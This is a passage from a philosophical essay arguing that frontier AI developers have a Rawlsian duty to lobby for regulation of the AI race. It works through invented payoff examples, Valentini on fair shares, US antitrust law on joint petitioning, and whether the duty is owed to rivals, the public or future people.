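A fine works only on companies that a government can reach. Suppose Alder and Birch are in a prisoner's dilemma, but Birch is abroad and the fine does not apply to it. A fine above 2 still makes Alder careful, so the public loses 5 instead of 10. But Alder now makes 2 instead of 4, while Birch makes 8. The rule still protects the public, but Alder, which wanted the rule when it covered both companies, now has a good reason to oppose it. The public might also gain less if Birch alone could cause a catastrophe. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, so the benefits of a common pace in the model depend on the rule covering every serious competitor.

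Governments can be caught in the same race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that countries may hesitate to adopt measures that slow their own developers if they think other countries are not doing the same. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a contest between the United States and China risks a race to the bottom on regulation as well as on safety practices. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which weakens the claim that American rules would simply give China the lead. They want the United States to make AI safer both on its own and with other countries.

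Cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety currently looks difficult. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president refused despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Cooperation may still be in both countries' interests. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country that loses the race still gets something if the outcome is safe, and gets more if the winner's advantage is small. Even a selfish government could then prefer a moratorium. A developer cannot bring about a moratorium, but it can stop telling its own government that the other side will never agree.

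Slow or incompetent governments are a problem for Ferretti because his argument relies on what governments can do "in principle (if not yet in practice)". If a regulator catches only one violation in four, a fine of 3 becomes an expected fine of 0.75, which is too small to change a company's decision about whether to go fast. The fine would have to be just over 8 to have the same effect as a fine of just over 2 that companies were certain to pay. According to an essay on Isabelle Ferreras's website, people inside the industry know much more about AI than regulators do, and know it sooner. This supports Ferretti's demand that companies supply information, but it also means that officials may have trouble telling when a company has left something out.

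Public regulation is not always stable either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2023 US executive order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement disappeared when the administration changed. A company's own policy could easily outlast such an order. In *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, Lechterman points out that theories of the division of moral labour also deal with how to distribute power across the branches of government. That distribution affects how long a rule is likely to last. If stability is one reason to prefer public rules, a developer should work for a statute, because it is harder to repeal than an executive order is to revoke.

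A statute can also be hard to correct when it is wrong. Maclure and Morin-Martel value law for making vague principles definite, but lawmakers can choose the wrong definition. Suppose Congress required every developer to run a particular set of tests for dangerous abilities. Within two years, models might have dangerous abilities that the tests do not cover, and companies would still spend their time on passing the old tests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that a safety requirement can backfire when competition is severe. In Gan's model, when a rule makes labs devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, they take computing power away from customers and race harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding a common limit on capability research lowers it to about 4 per cent.

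A developer is well placed to notice such mistakes, since its staff will know when a required test has become useless. It should not use the danger of bad standards as a reason to have none, because in both invented races having no standards leaves everyone going fast. It would do better to ask for a statute that fixes the aim and the penalties but lets a regulator revise the tests, and then tell the regulator when a test stops working.

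## What the duty may cost, and what changes when rivals refuse

A developer that lobbies for a good statute has to pay for the campaign and, if the campaign succeeds, comply with the law. Some critics will say it should also slow down in the meantime, whatever its rivals do. Rawls's duty applies at least when meeting it does not cost the duty-holder too much, so when a company says that regulation is too expensive, it matters which of these costs it means.

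### Campaigning, obeying and slowing down alone

In the invented races between Alder and Birch, Alder does better under a rule that makes both companies careful than by slowing down alone. If it slows down alone, it makes 2 in either race, which is 2 less than it would otherwise make in the prisoner's dilemma and 5 less in the deadlock. Under the rule it makes 6 in either race, so it gains 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and loses only 1 in the deadlock.

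Now suppose that Alder loses 0.1 by lobbying for the rule, and that its lobbying raises the chance that the rule passes by 10 percentage points. In the deadlock, Alder would lose 1 if the rule passed, so the extra chance adds an average loss of 0.1 and brings its total loss to 0.2. The rule would save the public 10, so the same extra chance saves the public 1 on average.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
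|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down alone | Alder loses 2, public saves 5 | Alder loses 5, public saves 5 |
| A rule binds both companies | Alder gains 2, public saves 10 | Alder loses 1, public saves 10 |
| Alder lobbies for the rule (on average) | Alder gains 0.1, public saves 1 | Alder loses 0.2, public saves 1 |

In the deadlock, each unit that Alder gives up saves the public 1 unit if Alder slows down alone and 5 if it lobbies. A chief executive who warns that regulation would destroy her company may be describing the loss from slowing down alone. A rule that also bound her rivals would spare her that loss.

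Lobbying does so much good for so little sacrifice only because Alder has influence. A rise of 10 points may be too high an estimate even for a large company. At 2 points, lobbying in the deadlock would still be worthwhile, since Alder would lose 0.12 and the public would gain 0.2. At 1 point, Alder would lose 0.11, slightly more than the 0.1 the public would gain. A start-up with little influence in Congress may be in that position.

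The calculation also changes if Birch is abroad and the rule cannot reach it, because obeying the rule then costs Alder as much as slowing down alone. In the deadlock, lobbying for a rule strict enough to make Alder careful would cost it 0.6 on average (0.1 for the campaign plus a tenth of 5) and save the public 0.5. Alder could reasonably call this too much, but it could still campaign for a treaty, or for a law that takes effect once other countries adopt similar ones.

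### What is too much for a company

Rawls had individuals in mind when he limited how much the duty can require people to sacrifice, and the limit makes sense for them because they have lives to lead besides improving institutions. A company has no such life. When it loses money, the loss falls on its shareholders, staff and customers, so whether the loss is too great depends on what it does to them. In the deadlock, the rule costs Alder a seventh of its profit. Spread across the shareholders of a large company, that loss would disappoint many people but ruin almost none of them. At a company already short of cash, the same loss might put everyone out of work.

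Some losses should not count at all. Alder makes 7 instead of 6 in the deadlock because other people bear the damage. If Heath is right that companies may not profit by pushing costs onto outsiders, Alder was never entitled to the extra unit, and losing it is a poor excuse. A factory that has to stop dumping waste in a river cannot complain about losing the money it saved on disposal. But a clumsy law could also take away profits a company earned without endangering anyone, and those losses do count.

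It is less clear whether a company may count the cost of obeying the law among the costs of lobbying for it. Rawls's duty is to help establish just arrangements, and the legislature decides whether to impose this law. But a company that campaigns for a law expects to have to obey it, so leaving that cost out entirely would be artificial. As a compromise, the sums above include the loss of 1 only to the extent that Alder's lobbying makes it more likely.

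Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an essay from Anthropic's research institute saying that the company expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to argue that a slowdown binding every developer is too heavy a burden.

The political theorist George Klosko has a different objection, that the cost limit makes the duty too weak to be of much use. In *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice* (1994), he calls a duty "weak" if it lapses when the cost is too high, and "strong" if it holds even at great inconvenience or harm to the people bound by it. His main target is Rawls's account of obedience. States require people to pay taxes and sometimes to risk their lives in war, and a weak duty cannot justify that. Klosko argues that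 people in the original position would accept a natural duty only if its benefits outweighed its costs. Because Rawls assumes that human benevolence is limited, they would not agree to make onerous sacrifices for a loose idea of the general good.

Klosko thinks a strong duty needs a different basis, which he finds in fairness. People who receive indispensable benefits, such as national defence and law and order, from the efforts of others must do their part in providing them. Fairness cannot support a strong duty to create an institution, because nobody has yet benefited from an institution that does not exist. He concludes that the institution-building duty can bind everyone, as a natural duty should, but is weak.

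In the case of AI developers, this is a smaller problem than it seems. Even a weak duty can require a company to spend 0.2 to save the public 1. Such a duty probably cannot require Alder to give up 5 of its 7 by slowing down on its own, so anyone who thinks a developer must do that needs another argument, such as one based on the duty not to endanger people.

On Klosko's account, fairness does not strengthen the duty here, because he reserves strong duties for benefits that people could not live satisfactory lives without. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Alder campaigns for the rule and wins, Birch gains 2 from a campaign it did nothing to support. Alder could call Birch a free rider, but Birch's gain is higher profits, which are not a benefit of that kind.

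### Valentini on fair shares

Free riding is a minor problem if Alder can win the campaign by itself, but a bigger one if the campaign needs Birch's help and Birch refuses. Valentini concludes that the more unjust a situation is because people refuse to do their part, the less the natural duty of justice requires of everyone else.

Valentini's argument starts from a distinction between justice and beneficence. Suppose Jenny runs a company that delivers food to disabled people, and Carl has paid for the service and depends on it. He has a right to his meals and can demand them. Now suppose Jenny meets Carl, poor and malnourished, while visiting a foreign country. She would act wrongly if she ignored him, but the food she gives him is hers, so he can ask for it but not demand it, and he should be grateful. In Valentini's terms, Jenny has a duty of justice in the first case and a duty of beneficence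 in the second. Valentini regards duties of justice as more stringent when the stakes are equal.

She then argues that other people have a right only to our fair share of the work of building just institutions, meaning the part we would have to do if everyone did theirs. In her example, a university's contracts give each academic a rigid set of tasks and do not let colleagues cover for one another, so when someone is away, classes do not take place and students get their marks late. The university ought to change the contracts. Seventy per cent of the staff campaign for the change and the other 30 per cent do nothing. With some extra effort, the 70 per cent could persuade the administration by themselves.

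It would be good of the 70 per cent to do the extra work, and Valentini accepts that it may even be the right thing to do. But she denies that the students can demand it. Their complaint is against the university and the 30 per cent, and if the 70 per cent do the extra work, the students should thank them. Valentini thinks that picking up the slack, or doing more than one's fair share because others do less than theirs, is normally a matter of beneficence.

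The same reasoning applies to lobbying. Suppose a successful campaign takes 0.2 and fair shares are equal, so Alder and Birch each owe 0.1. Birch refuses to contribute. Alder could easily contribute the whole 0.2, but on Valentini's view the public has no right to more than 0.1 from Alder. People who suffer because the law fails to pass should blame Birch.

One objection is that late marks are trivial compared with a catastrophe. Valentini replies that high stakes can make a duty weightier without changing whom it is owed to. If reform would lift people out of severe poverty, those who have done their share may have a weighty duty to do more, but the poor still have no right to demand it from them in particular.

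She accepts that a contract or a role can give people a duty of justice to pick up the slack. At a university where everyone understands that colleagues cover for one another, Sam, a politics professor, owes it to the students to replace a colleague, Tom, at an important meeting. Several AI developers could create such a duty for themselves by founding a body to campaign for regulation and agreeing to make up any member's missing contribution. Each would then owe the others more than its ordinary share.

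Valentini leaves open how to calculate fair shares. In a footnote she mentions a person's capacity, how far they have benefited from the injustice, and whether they helped to cause it. By any of these standards, a leading developer's share would be much larger than a citizen's, and probably larger than a smaller rival's. It would have to do a great deal before it exceeded that share to make up for others who did less.

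### When a fair share would be pointless

If nearly everyone refuses, Valentini thinks justice may not require people to do even their fair share. She imagines John, a shopkeeper who decides that Britain is unjust to its poor. Doing his part would mean giving some of his income to campaigns for social justice and putting off a refurbishment that would bring in customers. He knows that very few other citizens will do the same and that reform needs a critical mass of supporters, so his money would be wasted. Valentini thinks insisting that he give it would be inefficient and unfair.

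In her starkest example, a boulder traps a couple in a cave. A group of tourists nearby could easily move it together, but one person pushing alone would achieve nothing and might do harm. None of them is willing to help, and they all know this. Several hours later, a local rescue team frees the couple, who by then have brain damage from lack of oxygen. Valentini concludes that no tourist violated a duty to push. She considers them bad people, just as someone who would let a child drown is a bad person even if he never meets a drowning child, but she holds none of them individually responsible for the injuries.

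Valentini, writing about poverty, applies the cave example to the world as a whole, which has no institution able to secure justice for everyone. A developer might apply it to the AI race, arguing that if its rivals will not support a law and lawmakers seem uninterested, its own efforts would be as useless as one tourist's push.

The comparison fails at an important point, because moving the boulder takes the tourists' combined strength, whereas Congress can regulate an industry even if every company in it opposes regulation. A company that slows down alone is something like a tourist pushing the boulder alone, although slowing down may do some good. Lobbying is more like telephoning the rescue team, which one tourist could have done without help.

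Valentini also qualifies her conclusion by requiring that a reasonable person be able to foresee, with a high degree of certainty, that the effort would be pointless, so doubt about whether it will work is no excuse. John is one of tens of millions of citizens, whereas a frontier developer is one of a handful of companies. When its rivals say that a bill would kill the industry, its support is good evidence that they are exaggerating. Valentini remarks that pessimism about global institutions may not excuse an actor as influential as China or the United States. An AI company has nothing like that power in general, but on a bill about its own industry, its position is probably closer to theirs than to John's.

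A developer has some evidence for pessimism about regulation. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that President Trump had rejected industry leaders' calls for regulation and claimed that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy". A strict federal law would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto. But states can pass their own laws, as California has, and a bill that fails in one Congress may pass in a later one. The prospects for regulation are uncertain, and Valentini excuses people only when they can be almost sure of failure.

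She adds that people should signal their willingness to do their share, except where doing so is manifestly pointless. Otherwise everyone may conclude from the general silence that nobody would help, and use that as an excuse. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs sent such a signal by signing a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and urged the government to back an international slowdown in the use of AI to build better AI (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their employers would give up very little by saying something similar about a particular bill.

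People who helped cause an injustice may have to work for reform even when they are virtually certain to fail, if that is the most credible way to express regret for their part in it. This might apply to frontier developers, who helped create the AI race, but it is the least convincing of Valentini's qualifications in their case. Slowing down a little would express regret more credibly than campaigning for a doomed bill while racing as hard as ever. The other qualifications are enough to deny a leading developer the excuse that its efforts would fail.

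A developer whose campaigning really would be useless should not keep all the money it saves by not campaigning. Valentini points out that John can afford to give more to Oxfam because he has avoided the costs of justice, and that he ought to do so. By analogy, the developer should spend more on other ways of protecting people, such as safety research that its rivals can use.

### Picking up the slack

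Philosophers who disagree about slack often discuss rescues. Miller, whose tests of responsibility Tseung applied to companies, imagines five people drowning in a lake and five bystanders who could each save one. He thinks justice requires each bystander to save one person. If one bystander walks away, he thinks any duty the others have to rescue the fifth person is humanitarian, because forcing people to do more than their fair share seems unjustifiable.

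Valentini notes that Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska reach different conclusions from Miller about such cases. Karnein's 2014 article is subtitled *Why There Is a Duty to Take Up the Slack*. It is easy to see why the fifth person in the water would find that position persuasive. She could tell a bystander who has already saved someone that she needs help just as much, and that it is not her fault that someone else went home.

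Valentini agrees that he may have to go back in. She even thinks others are sometimes permitted to force him, although doing so would infringe his rights. They should then apologise to him and, ideally, make the person who left compensate him. So if Alder pays for the whole campaign, it has a grievance against Birch, even though the public has none against Alder.

Michael Kates, as Valentini reports him, holds that fairness does not require people to pick up the slack but that the duty of mutual aid may, when others have urgent needs. That is close to Valentini's own view, except that Kates counts both as demands of justice. The classification matters because if Alder's extra effort is a matter of beneficence, the duty to make it is less stringent, and Alder has some discretion about how to help. It might prefer to build a hospital. But Valentini adds that when contributing to reform is clearly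 the most effective way of helping, people who take beneficence seriously must do so. For a company with few rivals and a good deal of influence in Congress, campaigning for a law is probably more effective than most of the alternatives, so in practice such a company has little discretion.

In the title of a 2012 article, Robert Goodin asks whether people can be "Excused by the Unwillingness of Others?" Each tourist outside the cave can say that pushing was pointless because the others would not push, but the others are relying on the same excuse. If that excuse is valid, all of them are excused, even though a couple suffer brain damage that a few minutes' work would have prevented.

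Each tourist could have said, "I'll push if you will." That takes almost no effort, and it removes the others' excuse that nobody else would help. The offer might not have worked in Valentini's example, because the tourists really are unwilling and all of them know it. AI companies know much less about one another. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would each back a strict bill provided the others did, but each keeps quiet because it expects the others to, then none of them has the tourists' excuse.

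### What antitrust law lets developers do together

A developer that offers to act if its competitors do may worry about antitrust liability. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, but courts treat a joint campaign for a law quite differently from a private agreement to slow development.

The protection for joint campaigns goes back to a dispute between railroads and truckers, who were competing to carry heavy freight over long distances in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Twenty-four eastern railroads hired a public relations firm to turn the public and lawmakers against trucks, and the firm made its publicity look like the spontaneous opinions of independent citizens. The truckers sued, complaining that the campaign had persuaded the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have let them carry heavier loads. Two lower courts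 ruled in their favour.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that result in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). It reasoned that competitors who jointly ask for a law are not agreeing to "jointly give up their trade freedom" or to take away the freedom of others, as the Sherman Act normally forbids. The government decides whether to pass the law, and it can represent people only if they are free to tell it what they want. The justices also did not want to read the act in a way that might infringe the constitutional right of petition. It made no difference that the railroads wanted to destroy the truckers' business. In *Pennington* (1965), the Court confirmed that joint efforts to influence officials are lawful even when the aim is to eliminate competition, a rule lawyers call the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

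The doctrine allows Anthropic and Google to meet, draft a licensing bill together and split the cost of promoting it, but a developer would have to watch several of its limits.

The best-known exception covers sham petitioning, which is only a pretext for interfering directly with a competitor's business. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993) that a lawsuit can count as a sham only if it is objectively baseless, so bad motives alone are not enough. An AI company that filed one groundless suit after another to delay a rival's release would risk losing the protection, but one that sincerely wanted a strict law would not, even if it also hoped the law would hurt its rivals. The law firm Epstein Becker & Green warns that false or misleading information may also forfeit the protection.

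The doctrine protects companies' requests to the government, but *What Encompasses Petitioning?*, a chapter in an antitrust handbook, explains that it does not cover anticompetitive conduct that takes place before the government approves it. Alder and Birch may campaign for a limit on the size of training runs, but they may not agree to observe that limit while Congress debates it. The chapter also discusses a case in which lawyers in the District of Columbia organised a boycott to make the city raise their fees for defending poor people. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not protect the boycott, although the lawyers wanted the government to act. AI companies that jointly refused to release new models until Congress passed a safety law would take a similar risk.

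Some lawyers think the protection is already too generous. Federal Trade Commission staff have warned that unnecessarily broad readings of it can shield abuses of government processes and impose significant costs on consumers. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the courts should overrule *Noerr*. But the essay accepts that the First Amendment protects legitimate petitioning, so honest lobbying would remain lawful even if they did.

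A private agreement to slow down has no comparable protection. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but condemn some kinds without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

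A safety defense might not help. Felstead describes a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." A court might see catastrophic risks to outsiders differently, but a company would have to go through years of litigation, at the risk of triple damages, to find out.

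On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. According to Fortune, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs say that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. The case appears to be undecided as of early December 2026, and it is far from obvious that a few public statements amount to an agreement.

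The suit does make it riskier for an executive to announce that her company will slow down if its competitors do, since plaintiffs could quote the announcement in a complaint. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or any agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. According to Huamani, they object to the companies' attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at certain thresholds, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. A developer that wants its rivals to know it would accept a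 slowdown can therefore tell Congress which law it would support.

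## To whom the duty is owed

Suppose a frontier developer believes the AI race is dangerous and could easily afford to campaign for a law, but stays silent. If its duty to help create just institutions is directed, meaning owed to particular parties, its silence wrongs someone. The most plausible candidates are rival developers, members of the public who bear the race's risks, and future people who will live with its consequences.

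### What depends on the answer

Someone who is owed a duty can usually do things about it that a bystander can't. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed three: she can release the other person from the duty, choose whether to enforce it after a breach, and give up the compensation that a breach would bring her. If a friend has promised to help Stephanie move house, only Stephanie can release him from the promise.

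A duty can be owed to someone even if no one has the power to cancel it. Julian Jonker gives examples in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*. People still owe the dead what they promised them, although the dead cannot release them from the promise. Someone who voluntarily accepts exploitative terms still seems to have a complaint against whoever imposed them. So a developer can't show that it owes future people nothing by pointing out that they can't release it.

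Jonker also argues that people who are not owed a duty may demand that someone perform it. Morality is everyone's business, and when a victim is too timid to stand up for herself, or doesn't know what is going on, it is good for others to insist on her behalf. A journalist may therefore tell OpenAI to support a sound bill, whoever it owes that support to. But the journalist cannot accept an apology on someone else's behalf. Jonker thinks that a person who breaches a directed duty fails to show that he takes the other person's interests seriously, and that an apology to her comes as close as anything can to putting that right.

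Some wrongs also seem to have no victim. Jonker takes an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who observed that people ordinarily call it wrong to cut down a redwood just for fun, although the person who does it need not have failed anyone. Jonker thinks a duty owed to no one constrains people's choices as firmly as a duty owed to someone. On this view, a company that concluded it owed its lobbying to no one would still be just as bound to lobby, though it would have no one to apologise to if it failed.

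### Persons generally

Rawls writes that people owe natural duties "not only to definite individuals", such as those who cooperate with them in some arrangement, but "to persons generally". The second phrase leaves open whether anyone in particular has a claim on the developer, but "not only" suggests that definite individuals are among those who do. His other natural duties are also owed to particular people. Everyone is owed the duty not to injure, for example, and a man who burns down Stephanie's house wrongs Stephanie, even if he has never met her.

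The duty to build institutions is harder to read this way because a breach doesn't have an identifiable victim. Suppose a town has no fire brigade, and the owner of its paint factory, who stores more flammable liquid than everyone else combined, refuses to support a proposal to start one. No house has burned down yet. Her neighbours still seem to have a complaint against her, but not the same one that the owner of a burned house would have later.

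Valentini's university example helps to explain the neighbours' complaint. Valentini thinks that when university staff ought to campaign for better contracts, they owe their fair share of the campaign to the students, whom the university fails under the existing contracts. By extension, people owe the work of creating an institution to those it would protect. The factory owner owes her support for the fire brigade to the householders, and an AI developer owes its support for a regulator to the people the regulator would protect.

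Rawls's duty of mutual respect, another natural duty, supports a more specific complaint. It requires people to be prepared to give reasons, in good faith, to those whose interests their actions materially affect. A developer with a good excuse for staying out of the debate over regulation would therefore still owe an explanation to the people it puts at risk, and explaining itself privately to a senator would not be enough.

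### Rivals

Kant argues that people who cannot avoid one another must submit to common laws, so rivals can demand this of each other. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter of his book on Kant, explains that people owe each other duties to restrict their conduct only as part of a system of reciprocal limits. Someone who does not restrict his own conduct may not force others to restrict theirs. He may only force them to join him under a common law. By analogy, Google could not insist that Anthropic slow down while refusing to do so itself, but it could insist that Anthropic accept a law that bound them both.

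It is less clear that a developer wrongs its rivals by refusing common rules. If, as Kant's argument implies, OpenAI suffers no injustice when Anthropic races against it, OpenAI has no obvious claim to an apology. But neither company can excuse the other for the wrong of being content to live without rules. Ripstein imagines a man with guard dogs and weapons who helps himself to a weaker neighbour's belongings. It may be prudent for the neighbour to give in, but on Kant's view the arrangement is still unacceptable, because people have a duty not to let others treat them as mere means. On this view, rivals can demand that a developer accept common rules, but they cannot waive the need for them.

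A rival might appeal to fairness instead. Rawls holds that when people limit their freedom under the rules of a just cooperative scheme, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have voluntarily accepted its benefits. In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch may feel cheated if it is careful while Alder goes fast. But unless the two had an agreement, there was no cooperative scheme for Alder to cheat on.

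The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are closer to having such a scheme. If one of them skipped its audits while the others paid for theirs, the others could fairly complain that it had not done the audits it agreed to. But the accord alone would not give them a right to that company's support for a statute.

The deadlock, in which both companies make more by racing than under a strong rule, shows why the duty can't be owed to rivals alone. If Alder owed its lobbying only to Birch, Birch would release it from the duty, and Alder would do the same for Birch. Both companies would then be free of the duty because they profit from the race it was supposed to end. They cannot release each other from a duty that is also owed to the people the race endangers.

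In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch would not waive its claim, since it gains from the rule. Even there, rivals have much less at stake than the public. Alder's campaign saves the public 1 on average but is worth only 0.2 to Birch, so Birch's interest adds only a little to Alder's reasons to campaign.

A developer can still have duties to its rivals. It should keep its agreements with them and tell lawmakers the truth about them. If it asks for a rule that limits them, it should accept the same limit itself. If a rival wants to escape the race and is willing to be bound, the developer should not obstruct it.

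An AI developer's rivals have no right to demand that it slow down alone, or to veto a rule that protects other people. On Heath's view, they also can't complain about losing profits that they made only by exposing outsiders to danger. A small company that a badly drafted licence fee would bankrupt has a legitimate complaint that the rule is unjust, but it could make the same complaint to the legislature.

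### The public, at home and abroad

The nurse in Ohio has a better claim than any rival. She did not agree to the risk, receives little of the profit, and has no say in how fast to go. Ripstein points out that Kant's argument about guarantees covers only acquired rights, such as property and contract rights. Her right not to have others interfere with her body does not depend on a guarantee, so she does not need to offer the developer anything in return.

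A person whom regulation would protect can demand that the developer do its fair share to get rules passed and be honest about the dangers, but not that it support the bill she prefers, since several different laws might protect her equally well.

Jonker's account of what a breach does to the victim suggests that a developer that could easily have helped, but didn't bother, failed to show that the victim's safety counted. This would be true even if the bill was going to fail anyway, so the developer could not defend its silence by saying that it made no difference.

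Redress is harder because, if a disaster followed, nobody could prove that the missing testimony would have got the bill passed, so nobody could work out what compensation the developer owed for not testifying. What it owed for damage done by its own model would be a separate question. The developer could apologise and then start doing the work it had neglected.

The nurse shares her claim with a great many people, and none of them can waive it for the others. If a passenger on a coach tells a drunk driver that he doesn't mind the risk, he speaks only for himself, and the driver still owes it to the other passengers to stop. One person's waiver has almost no practical effect on the duty to seek a law on frontier AI, because nobody can pass the law for only some of the people in danger. Each person can likewise forgive the developer only for herself.

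The commentary *The Law of Peoples* describes Rawls's natural duties of justice, mutual respect and mutual aid as owed by individuals to everyone in the world. It also explains why Rawls nevertheless treats justice within a society separately from justice between societies. A society enforces its rules by coercion and its members can't avoid them, so the rules must be ones that all of them can reasonably accept. Relations between societies are normally voluntary and limited to the treaties they sign. Cosmopolitans, who think national borders have only secondary moral importance, object that global relations also shape people's lives profoundly, so the difference is one of degree.

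The cosmopolitans have a good point about AI, because the risk is not voluntary. Bangladesh can't decline the effects of a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet the way it can decline a trade treaty. Someone in Dhaka would be as exposed as a nurse in Ohio.

The person in Dhaka is worse off than the nurse in one respect. Valentini holds that a capable state owes it to its own members to protect their rights, and that they can put pressure on it if it fails. The nurse can therefore complain to Congress as well as to the developer, and she can vote. The person in Dhaka can't vote in American elections, and her own government has little power over how a company in San Francisco trains its models. A developer that speaks up for her may be one of the few American participants in the debate with a reason to mention her.

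Even a developer that works only for a law at home must therefore consider the safety of people abroad when it decides what to ask for. Suppose a bill required companies to test models before selling them in the United States but let them release untested versions everywhere else. The bill might satisfy American voters and would cost the companies less than a general rule. A developer that pushed for this exemption would wrong the people abroad who used the untested versions, even if the law protected the nurse.

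### Future people

Rawls discussed duties to future generations in section 44 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he asked how much each generation should save for later ones. The people in the original position don't know which generation they belong to, but they know that they are contemporaries. This creates a difficulty, because nothing they decide can change whether earlier generations saved, and if they cared only about themselves they would have no reason to save.

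Rawls therefore adds the assumptions that the people behind the veil care at least about their more immediate descendants, as heads of families might, and that they must choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. They then compare how much they would be willing to save for their children and grandchildren with how much they would feel entitled to expect from their parents and grandparents. The fair rate of saving is one that seems reasonable from both sides.

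The result is the just savings principle, which sets lower savings rates for poor societies and higher ones for richer societies. Once just institutions are firmly established and everyone can make effective use of the basic liberties, the required saving falls to zero, and a society need only maintain its institutions and their material base.

For Rawls, the purpose of saving is to make just institutions possible, not to make later people rich. Each generation passes on knowledge, culture and skills as well as factories and machines. He thinks a just society does not need great wealth and that, beyond some point, such wealth is more likely to be a hindrance. He describes the savings principle as an interpretation of the natural duty to uphold and further just institutions, so the duty at issue for AI developers already extends to later generations.

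Rawls's principle would condemn the race if it left people's grandchildren without courts that worked or elections that decided anything, even if developers were right that it would make those grandchildren much richer. Rawls also rejects giving future people less weight merely because they come later. He says that the living may wrong their descendants by doing so, which suggests that he thought of these duties as owed to those descendants.

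That future people can't demand anything yet is not a serious objection to owing them the duty. A newborn baby can't demand anything either, and other people can speak up for both. Nor does it help the developer that people born in 2060 can't release it from the duty now. A company can outlast its managers, so the developer might still exist to apologise to those people.

The non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit explored in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, is more difficult. Each person's existence depends on who conceived them and when, and a small change of timing would have produced someone else. Parfit compares a policy of conserving resources with one of depleting them. Depletion makes life slightly better for present people and worse for later people. Over several generations, the choice of policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so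 the later people who live with the effects of depletion would never have been born under conservation. If their lives are worth living, depletion has not made them worse off, and it is hard to see what they can complain about.

The non-identity problem applies to AI regulation. Suppose Congress would have passed a strong law in 2027 if the leading developers had supported it, but they stayed silent. By 2090 AI systems run so much of the government that voters can change very little. A woman born in 2060 resents this. But the law would have changed the pace of AI, which would have changed where her grandparents worked and probably whether they ever met. If the developers had supported the law, she would probably not exist, so she cannot say that their silence made her life worse than it would otherwise have been.

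The difficulty does not arise for people already alive. If the disaster Amodei fears came soon, almost all its victims would be people alive today. The difficulty matters most for slow changes, such as a gradual loss of control over public institutions.

One reply is that people can have a complaint without being worse off. Someone who accepts exploitative terms may be better off than if she had been offered nothing, and may still have a complaint about the terms. The woman born in 2060 could similarly complain that earlier people had not left her the institutions that each generation owes the next. Rawls says that no generation can find fault with another if both have followed the savings principle, which implies that a generation that receives less than its due can find fault. It is strange for her to object to something without which she would not exist, but people whose grandparents met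 because of a war can still condemn the war.

Another reply is that a duty can concern future people without being owed to any one of them. An architect who designs a school staircase must make it safe for whichever children climb it fifty years from now. She does not need to know who they will be, and she could not excuse an unsafe staircase by saying that a different one might have led to the birth of different children. Parfit himself looked for an impersonal principle of this kind, which would compare how well people's lives go under each policy, whoever those people are.

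The second reply is safer because it doesn't depend on finding a victim. It also accounts for what would be lost if the race ended in human extinction. Everyone alive at the time would have an overwhelming complaint, but no future people would exist to have one. Only a duty that is not owed to particular future people could count the loss of all later lives. Some philosophers would deny that this is a further loss, since they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. They could still accept the duty to everyone alive.

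### One group, everyone or no one

If a developer owed its lobbying to only one group, the public would be the best candidate, but choosing only the American public would leave out others who are equally exposed to the risks. The simplest alternative is that the duty is owed to no one, as a duty to preserve a redwood might be. This view would cover future people and avoid any argument about who has standing, but it is unconvincing about people who are alive now. Suppose the owner of a paint factory opposed creating a fire brigade, and a fire at the factory then burned down a street. It would be odd to tell the families who lived there that the owner had done wrong but had not wronged them.

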